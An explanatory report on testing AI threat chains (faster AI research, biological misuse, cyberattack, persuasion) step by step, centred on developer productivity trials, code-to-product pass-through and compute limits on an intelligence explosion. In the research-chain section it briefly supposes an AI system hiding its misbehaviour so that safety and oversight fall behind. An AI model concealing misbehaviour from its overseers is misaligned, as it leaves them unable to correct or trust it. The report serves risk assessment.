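# Testing AI threat chains link by link when the final outcome cannot be observed

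## What is an AI threat chain, and why are its links tested separately?

A threat chain is a proposed sequence of causes and effects that leads from an AI capability to a serious harm. Each step is a link, and the harm at the end is the endpoint. For a chatbot to help a terrorist start an epidemic, for example, it would have to give good advice, the advice would have to get an untrained person through difficult laboratory work, the work would have to produce a weapon, and the weapon would have to reach its victims. Nuclear power engineers have long analysed accidents this way. Warnings about AI often left out these steps, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found few accounts that led step by step from present systems to a catastrophe.

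The number of links in a chain is partly a choice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) generally splits a scenario until an expert could estimate each step. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but they leave out routes that a broader judgement would have included. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, so that the steps no longer describe one coherent attack.

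### Four chains

Researchers have measured parts of the following four chains.

| | Faster AI research | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | AI tools speed up individual developers | An AI model gives a novice sound laboratory advice | An AI model solves separate hacking problems | An AI-written message or a chatbot reaches voters |
| Step 2 | Faster developers speed up AI research as a whole | The novice completes single laboratory tasks | The model combines these skills into a complete intrusion | Voters who see the message change their opinion |
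| Step 3 | New AI capabilities arrive sooner | The novice completes the whole sequence of tasks | Attackers repeat the intrusion against real, defended networks | The change lasts and alters how they vote |
| Step 4 | Safeguards and human oversight fall behind | The work yields a weapon, and someone releases it | The intruders turn their access into theft or disruption | Enough votes shift in the places that decide the result |
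| Endpoint | A serious harm that timely safeguards would have prevented | A mass-casualty attack | Major damage to an economy or a vital service | A different winner |

The research chain is the least settled. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think that some acceleration is plausible, but that it could help as well as harm, because automated researchers could also work on safety and build better tools for oversight. They worry about the fourth step because safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if an AI system hides its misbehaviour, and so may be harder to speed up. A shortage of computing power could also reduce the acceleration well before that step.

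The obstacles in the biological chain differ by stage. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) separate stages where an attacker mainly lacks information from stages that require materials, equipment or hands-on skill. A chatbot helps most with information. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation is weakening the physical barriers too.

The early links of the cyber chain are easier to test because a computer network can be simulated and attacked without hurting anyone. In politics, researchers long overlooked the first link. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, and campaigns spend a great deal of money just to get attention. Most experiments show participants the message directly, so they measure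 only whether participants accept it.

### Why nobody can measure the endpoint

Some of the final outcomes in AI threat chains have never occurred. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so there are no outcomes against which to check a model of that risk. Elections happen often, but nobody can rerun one without the AI to see whether the result changes. In cases where an experiment would settle the question, running it would mean causing the harm.

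The cyber chain is a partial exception, because lesser attacks happen constantly and leave records. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems among the AI risks that have already caused considerable harm. It describes even the triggering conditions for catastrophic risks as poorly understood.

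A forecast of a rare outcome is almost impossible to score. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days can check whether about 70 of them were wet. But suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a mass-casualty attack at 1% a year. If that is right, the probability of ten years without an attack is about 90%. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the probability is about 99%. A decade without an attack is therefore only weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates. It would be strong evidence against a forecast of 50% a year, and Murray and colleagues accept that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on that risk, but the dispute is mostly about numbers far below the bound.

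Governments still have to decide whether to act before the evidence is conclusive, a problem that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. Link tests, each of which measures one link on its own, can provide some evidence in the meantime. AI companies also rely on them. Meta, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, describes its threat scenarios as an "essential part of the end-to-end pathway" and promises further scenarios if a model is found to enable that part. This reasoning is sound but limited, because a route is closed if nobody can complete an essential step, but if somebody can, the remaining barriers still need testing.

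### The arithmetic of a chain

Write L1 for the success of the first link, L2 for the success of the second, and so on. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is then

P(chain) = P(L1) × P(L2 given L1) × P(L3 given L1 and L2) × …

A chain of four links, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about 6%. Anterola and colleagues stress that multiplying the links' probabilities gives the exact probability of the chain, provided that each one is the probability of a step *given* that all the earlier steps succeeded.

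Studies can easily fail to meet that condition. Suppose half of all novices can do laboratory task A and half can do task B. If the two abilities are independent, a quarter of novices can do both. But if the same careful people tend to succeed at both, so that 90% of those who can do A can also do B, then 45% can do both. Researchers who tested A on one group and B on another would find 50% for each task in either case, so they could not tell whether 25% or 45% of novices can do both. Anterola and colleagues expect this kind of overlap in biology, because the hands-on skill that gets a team through one stage also helps it in the next.

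The result of a link test also depends on where the test starts. Each link produces an intermediate result, called the mediator, which the next link uses. A link test usually supplies a clean mediator, but in a real chain each step starts from whatever the previous one produced. For example, in one widely used simulated corporate network, the testers give the attacker a fixed entry point, so the results don't show whether the attacker would have got in.

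The product also covers only one route, and attackers can often choose among several. Suppose tricking an employee gets an intruder into a network 30% of the time, and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time. If the two are independent, an intruder who tries both gets in with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%, so multiplying along a single route would understate the danger. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. One of them pointed out that finding no benefit from AI on one pathway does not rule out a benefit on pathways nobody studied.

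### How likely a step is, and how much AI changes it

A link test can measure how likely a step is to succeed or how much AI changes that likelihood, and one can be high while the other is low. If 90% of novices complete a simple task with or without AI, the step is easy and AI adds nothing. If AI raises success at a hard task from 1% to 3%, the step remains unlikely even though AI has tripled the chance of completing it. The product rule uses the probability of success at each step. To attribute added risk to AI, evaluators need the change in probability, which is why formal risk models estimate the harm with AI and subtract the harm that would have happened anyway.

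Company safety policies differ in whether they base thresholds on capability or expected harm. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk depended on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much expected harm the model adds. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

The difference is usually called uplift, but the word is used loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists meanings that include any improvement in human performance, help to bad actors in particular, and the gain of one model version over the last. In its most useful, narrow sense, uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. It can be zero or negative despite its name, and at least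 one trial with software developers found no improvement.

### Kinds of link test

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that an AI model attempts alone. Researchers can rerun it on every new model, which makes it good for tracking capability, but it doesn't measure what people can do with a model's help. In early 2025, AI models were already outscoring biology experts on laboratory questions, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments, according to an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

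A randomised controlled trial gets closer. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Chen and colleagues, for instance, assigned participants to talk with a chatbot arguing for an immigration policy, watch a human advocate, or watch a video on an unrelated subject as a placebo. But trials are slow. The METR essay describes one with 153 laboratory novices that took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

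Simulations let researchers study several links together. In a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, an AI agent can attempt dozens of attack steps in a single run. This makes the run an end-to-end test, although it stops before any real damage occurs. Other simulations are calculations. For example, Chen and colleagues combined their experimental results with the real-world costs of reaching voters to estimate the cost of changing one voter's mind.

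Field data, such as incident reports, company records and election returns, cover real outcomes, but nobody has arranged a fair comparison. Murray and colleagues also found too few reports of AI-related incidents for solid statistics. Surveys fill gaps by asking staff how much faster they work or experts how likely an attack is, but the beliefs they collect can be very wrong. Chen and colleagues, for example, criticise an OpenAI risk assessment for relying on people's ratings of how persuasive a message *seems*, which rarely track how much it changes opinion.

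With any of these methods, researchers must decide beforehand whom to test, what to compare them with, and which outcome to measure. No laboratory can recruit actual terrorists, so students or professionals, whose skill with AI varies, stand in for them. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice at using AI, but possibly much more for the same person six months later. When an AI system is tested alone, researchers must also specify its tools and computing budget. On the simulated corporate network, success kept rising without levelling off as testers let models process more text, so a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one.

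Choosing what to compare AI with is harder than it looks. Biological trials commonly compare AI access with basic internet access, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now contain AI. In Chen and colleagues' persuasion experiments, chatbots were clearly more persuasive than a placebo but not more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Only the comparison with advertisements bears on whether AI gives campaigns a new power. The answer also changes over time, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models do outperform campaign advertisements.

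### How to read a trial result

A hypothetical study randomly assigns 200 people without laboratory training to two groups of 100, one with AI and the internet and the other with the internet alone. After a week, 30 people in the AI group have completed a task, compared with 20 in the other group. Because the assignment was random, the groups should not differ systematically in talent or effort, so a gap too large to be luck must come from the AI. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

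The 10-point gap could be luck. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the researchers repeated the trial, is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 6 points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +22 points. Over many repeated trials, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from AI doing slight harm to AI more than doubling the success rate. Because the interval includes zero, researchers would report "no significant effect", but that would not show that AI doesn't help. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 6 and 14 points, which would be strong evidence that AI helps.

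Trials are usually small. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants, just over half the number in this example.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating such a result without making broader claims that would need more evidence. For the example, the statement would be: "Among people without laboratory training, access to this AI model changed task completion by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 22), compared with the internet alone, over one week."

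A threat chain needs much more than that, because the trial of its next link may involve different people, a newer model and a different comparison, and may start from a mediator that the people in the first trial could never have produced. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI showed signs of helping at individual steps but had no significant effect on whether participants completed the core tasks as a set. It is therefore an open question whether confirming each link separately validates the whole chain.

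## Do AI tools make software developers faster?

The chain that runs through faster AI research begins with the assumption that individual developers get more done with AI tools than without them. This link is fairly easy to test, because developers can time their work and nobody is harmed. METR has run three experiments on it since early 2025. In the first, developers were slower with AI. In the second, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR distrusted its own result. The third compared two AI models and did not test developers working without AI.

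### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 contributors to open-source projects who had worked on those projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and held contributors to high standards. METR paid the participants $150 an hour.

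Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They submitted the finished work for the project's normal review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported how long it had all taken.

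The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not make them look more productive by inflating the amount of work. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed tasks, and those counts rise when developers write wordier code or split one task into three.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI group happened to have slightly harder tasks, and the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for this. Because the interval only just excludes zero, the trial is weak evidence of the slowdown's exact size, but it is much stronger evidence against the large speed-up that nearly everyone had expected.

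The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts, who could earn money for accurate forecasts, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. They were reasonably good at estimating how long a task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the developers had little chance to notice their mistake.

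Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, which gives some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output, and doing nothing visible on the screen.

The researchers then examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help. They already knew the code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI did worse in projects like these. AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up AI-written code. Finally,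 much of what a contributor to an old project needs to know isn't written down.

Inexperience may also explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. However, those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They still list this explanation as unresolved, which seems right, because several hundred hours of practice might make a difference. Developers also wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, so some may have done more than the task required. With so few tasks, comparisons between subgroups can only suggest causes.

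One participant, the only active maintainer of a million-line program that imitates much of a web browser, did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI. The AI ignored the project's style even when neighbouring folders were full of examples, and it reproduced outdated versions of web standards from its training data instead of following the current text. One task the participant expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours. Getting the AI to write repetitive tests felt like a game and was more fun than typing them, but in retrospect the participant did not think it was faster. Later AI systems still had trouble fitting into established projects. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

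Becker and colleagues thought their result was compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects, or for people working on code they don't know. It also did not rule out that better instructions, more computing power per task or later models could speed up the same developers on the same projects. Even in 2025, AI agents (programs that carry out a task on their own) could often get the core of a task right on several of these projects, though they left out documentation and tests.

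Earlier trials had mostly found speed-ups, and differences in people and tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server, and AI made them 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the models trained on. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that in three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. METR's participants were highly experienced and had years of knowledge that the AI lacked. Results also differ among field experiments. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites some that found no significant change in the number of code changes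 that projects accepted, and another that found a significant increase.

The 2025 result is now out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR ran into that difficulty within months of its first trial.

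### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and METR again randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
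| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| 95% confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, and the one for returning developers overlaps the interval from the first trial, so their apparent shift from losing time to saving it may not be real. METR also distrusts the estimates themselves, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they offered.

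A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even if they were paid and could choose the tasks. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the hourly pay by two thirds, which probably made recruitment harder. The developers who refused probably expected the most from AI, so the trial lost people who may have been saving the most time.

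Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had kept some tasks off their lists because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks can make the measured saving too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer leaves out three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers will measure a fall from 14 hours to 12.5, a saving of only about 11%.

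The study also lost tasks after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would have made work without AI look faster than it was.

Agents made it hard to record how long a task took. A developer can give an agent one task and work on another while it runs. If the agent takes an hour and the developer spends 50 minutes of it on something else, the first task could count as an hour or as ten minutes. Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, so comparing times alone could miss a difference in the results.

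METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its raw estimates were probably too low. Its reasoning is convincing about the direction of the error but doesn't establish its size. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate it roughly. In the published data, AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected it to save at least an hour. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that their gains resembled the largest in the data, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high estimate, but the calculation is still limited to the range of gains on tasks that developers submitted. Cutting a task from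 20 hours to two would probably be a gain well outside that range.

Trials may also be biased in the other direction, towards overstating the gain from AI. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who have got used to AI are now much slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. If so, a trial that compares their work with and without AI will find a larger gain than AI has added since then. Whether this counts as an error depends on the trial's purpose. A company considering cancelling its AI subscriptions needs to know how its present staff would cope. Measuring how much faster people write software than they did in 2022 requires a comparison group of developers who haven't got used to AI, and few of them are left.

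### Comparing one AI model with another

Developers who refuse to work without AI may still accept a random choice between two AI models. Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes timing engineers on the same set of tasks whenever a new model comes out, which would cost roughly $10,000 a model for 50 one-hour tasks. The engineers would have to swap tasks between rounds, because people are quicker at tasks they have seen before.

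METR tried a small version of this in November 2026. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which all participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run as fast as possible. They worked with either Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

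The design avoids most of the second trial's problems. METR set the task, so nobody could withhold it. The script's running time also gives everyone's work a common score, so differences in quality no longer distort the comparison.

But the factor of 1.8 compares a newer model with an older one, Opus 4.6. The gain over working without AI would be 1.8 times the gain from Opus 4.6 on this task, which the pilot did not measure. The pilot also covers only one task, with an unusually clear measure of success. And a speed-up can come with only a small improvement in the result. If most of the possible improvement comes early and progress then becomes very slow, one group can reach a given level hours before the other and still finish with a script that is only slightly faster.

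Better models have made less visible difference to everyday work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied what happened when a US export-control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub, where developers store code and propose changes to it, and compared them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. The share of proposed changes accepted into a project's code within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched to the new model got 2.4% more changes accepted per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

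This does not contradict the pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's comparison, so Fable 5 had less of an advantage over it. Projects were also already accepting about 93% of these developers' changes before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of accepted changes that Hua checked, 95% had been accepted by the same person who proposed them. Hua also had no record of working hours, so a developer who lost the better model and worked late to keep up would look just as productive. The study is evidence against the idea that each new model greatly increases the amount of finished code, but it can't show how much time the models save.

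### Speed and value

Researchers use "productivity" to mean many things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity or related concepts, while a typical study used only five. For AI research, the most important distinction is between speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (how much more useful work a person produces).

AI can speed up people's work by more than it raises the value of that work, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. Imagine a researcher who used to spend a 40-hour week on experiments that AI can't speed up, so the same experiments would still take 40 hours. With AI, the researcher can build a data dashboard in two hours instead of 20, and each dashboard is worth as much as three hours of experiments. The researcher now builds five dashboards a week and spends the other 30 hours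 on experiments. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 30 + 100 = 130 hours, so the researcher is 3.25 times as fast. But the work is worth only as much as 30 + 15 = 45 hours of experiments, so its value has risen by a factor of about 1.13.

According to AI Today's *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR has argued that we should generally expect this ordering, with the smallest gain on old tasks, the largest on new tasks, and the gain in value somewhere between. Someone who chooses sensibly will only replace old tasks with something at least as valuable, so value rises at least as much as speed on the old tasks. Value rises less than speed on the new tasks because those include work that wasn't worth doing when it was slow.

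METR asked about both speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students, founders and managers. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These results are consistent with METR's expectation that speed overstates the gain that matters for AI research, but they don't show that either the speed or the value estimates are accurate.

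There are good reasons to doubt both. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points on average, immediately after doing the work. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. So nobody can work out the real gain by subtracting a standard amount from a survey answer, especially now that the tools have changed so much.

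METR found other warning signs in the answers. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Looking back, the median respondent estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown. The two results could both be true, since the people and the measure were different, but the survey gives little reason to think its respondents judged any better than the developers in the trial.

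### From developers to AI research

METR (2026) counts such studies among several imperfect sources of evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first trial probably understated the benefit to researchers even in 2025. It tested people on old, very large projects they knew well, whereas research code is often new and short-lived, which is closer to the conditions in which Becker and colleagues thought AI might help a lot. The 2026 pilot used a task much more like AI research, but it settled in advance which problem to work on and what ambiguous results meant, and deciding those things is part of a researcher's job.

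Coding is also only part of the work, as Kwa (2026) notes in response to Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa still calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, if a line of code is as useful as it used to be and some standard economic assumptions hold. The first condition is hard to meet because AI easily produces extra code.

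A randomised trial could in principle measure how much faster an AI researcher completes a realistic project with AI tools. It would not show whether the whole laboratory gets better models sooner, because colleagues share computing power and wait for one another's results. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR relied mainly on the performance of successive models, records of computing and staffing, surveys and interviews when it examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

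## Do faster developers lead to faster AI progress?

Faster developers bring the next AI model sooner only if their extra code becomes finished software, the software helps researchers learn something, and what they learn improves the model. Some of the gain can be lost at each step, and economists call the share that reaches a later step the pass-through. Records from hundreds of software firms suggest that little of the gain in code has reached finished products. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

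### From code to finished software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change in output at a firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted yet. If output rises by 15% at the first firm and by 5% at the others, the estimated effect of the tools is 10 percentage points. This estimate is right only if output would have grown equally at all the firms without the tools. Chen and Stratton think this plausible, because the timing of adoption depends heavily on how long each firm spends on security checks, legal approval and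 pilots. The evidence is still weaker than random assignment would give, since a firm that is about to grow might also hurry its approvals.

They studied agents separately from assistants, which suggest code as a developer works.

| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
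| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

Work counted as finished when a team closed the task or project in the project management program Jira. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work. If code output really rose by 30%, finished work rose at most about 40% as much, and it may not have risen at all.

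Chen and Stratton found no sign that teams were finishing the same number of tasks but taking on bigger ones. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average did not detectably change. There is also no clear evidence that firms used the gain to cut staff. The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, although a fall of up to 13.8% among engineers remains possible.

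Chen and Stratton trace the missing gain from agents to code review, in which colleagues check a change before it goes into use. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review had become a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process even when other steps improve. For example, a team with 100 hours a week for review could finish 100 changes if each took one hour to review. If agents raised the number of changes to 123 but each took 1.2 hours to review, the team would finish only about 83 a week.

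AI companies may lose less of the gain. Researchers often run a piece of experimental code once and throw it away, so it needs less review than code that customers will depend on for years. The data also end before models such as Fable 5 came out. But the amount of code is a poor guide to progress at AI companies too. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

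### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described this kind of limit in 1967, in an argument about how much faster programs could run on many processors at once. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose coding takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and AI makes coding s times as fast. If the project used to take one unit of time, the other work still takes 1 − p and the coding now takes p/s. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

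1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and becomes three times as fast, the project takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the original time, so it is 1.25 times as fast. Making coding ten times as fast would raise this only to 1.37. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 0.7 of the original time, so the project could be at most 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. To double the project's speed, AI would have to speed up more than half of the work, or make half of it instantaneous.

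The law assumes a fixed list of tasks that people do one after another, but AI can add tasks. If checking AI-written code takes an extra 5% of the original time, the gain in the example falls from 1.25 to 1.18. But researchers can also reorganise their work to spend less time waiting on slow steps, for instance by writing the code for a second experiment while the first one runs.

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering. METR recently added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose what to study, choosing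 will take up a growing share of research time as everything else gets faster.

### Does computing power hold research back?

Experiments may be the slowest part of a project. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train models with it, which takes computing power. AI could make research labour very cheap without adding any chips. Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

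Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of computing power to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power fairly easily. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard formula for research effort:

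F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the computing power available for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The next table shows how much research effort grows under this formula when labour becomes abundant, with equal weights and a fixed number of chips. The rows for 0 and 1 are limiting cases.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
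|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

Research effort keeps growing as labour is added if σ is 2.58, but if σ is 0.5, a thousand times the labour doubles research effort and adding more has no further effect.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the firms bought far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this gives a σ of 2.58. But as the best models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them. When the input was instead the number of experiments a firm could afford at close to the size of the latest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves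 nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about a software-only intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement in algorithms with a fixed number of chips. Such an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it would require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that even a fixed team of humans would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

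Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which estimate is right. They did not know how each firm divided its computing power between research and training, so they applied a ratio of one to three, reported for OpenAI in 2024, to every firm and every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

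*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed. It accepts that limited computing power would probably prevent a software-driven explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but finds it unclear whether they must, since researchers might test ideas on small models. If results carried over from models a thousandth of the size, a firm could run 1,000 experiments with the computing power of one full-size experiment. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction in the computing power needed per experiment does not change the conditions for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Other theoretical work, such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves these bottlenecks out, so it can't settle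 the dispute.

Even with enough chips, one speed-up may not lead to more, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when better AI would keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. For this to happen in their model, a 1% improvement in algorithms must raise the rate at which new improvements arrive by more than 1%. Part of that increase comes through AI capability, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of this feedback is the product of these two effects, so weakness in either one reduces it.

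Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. They calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. But the 9% is based on speed-ups reported by engineers, which may be far too high.

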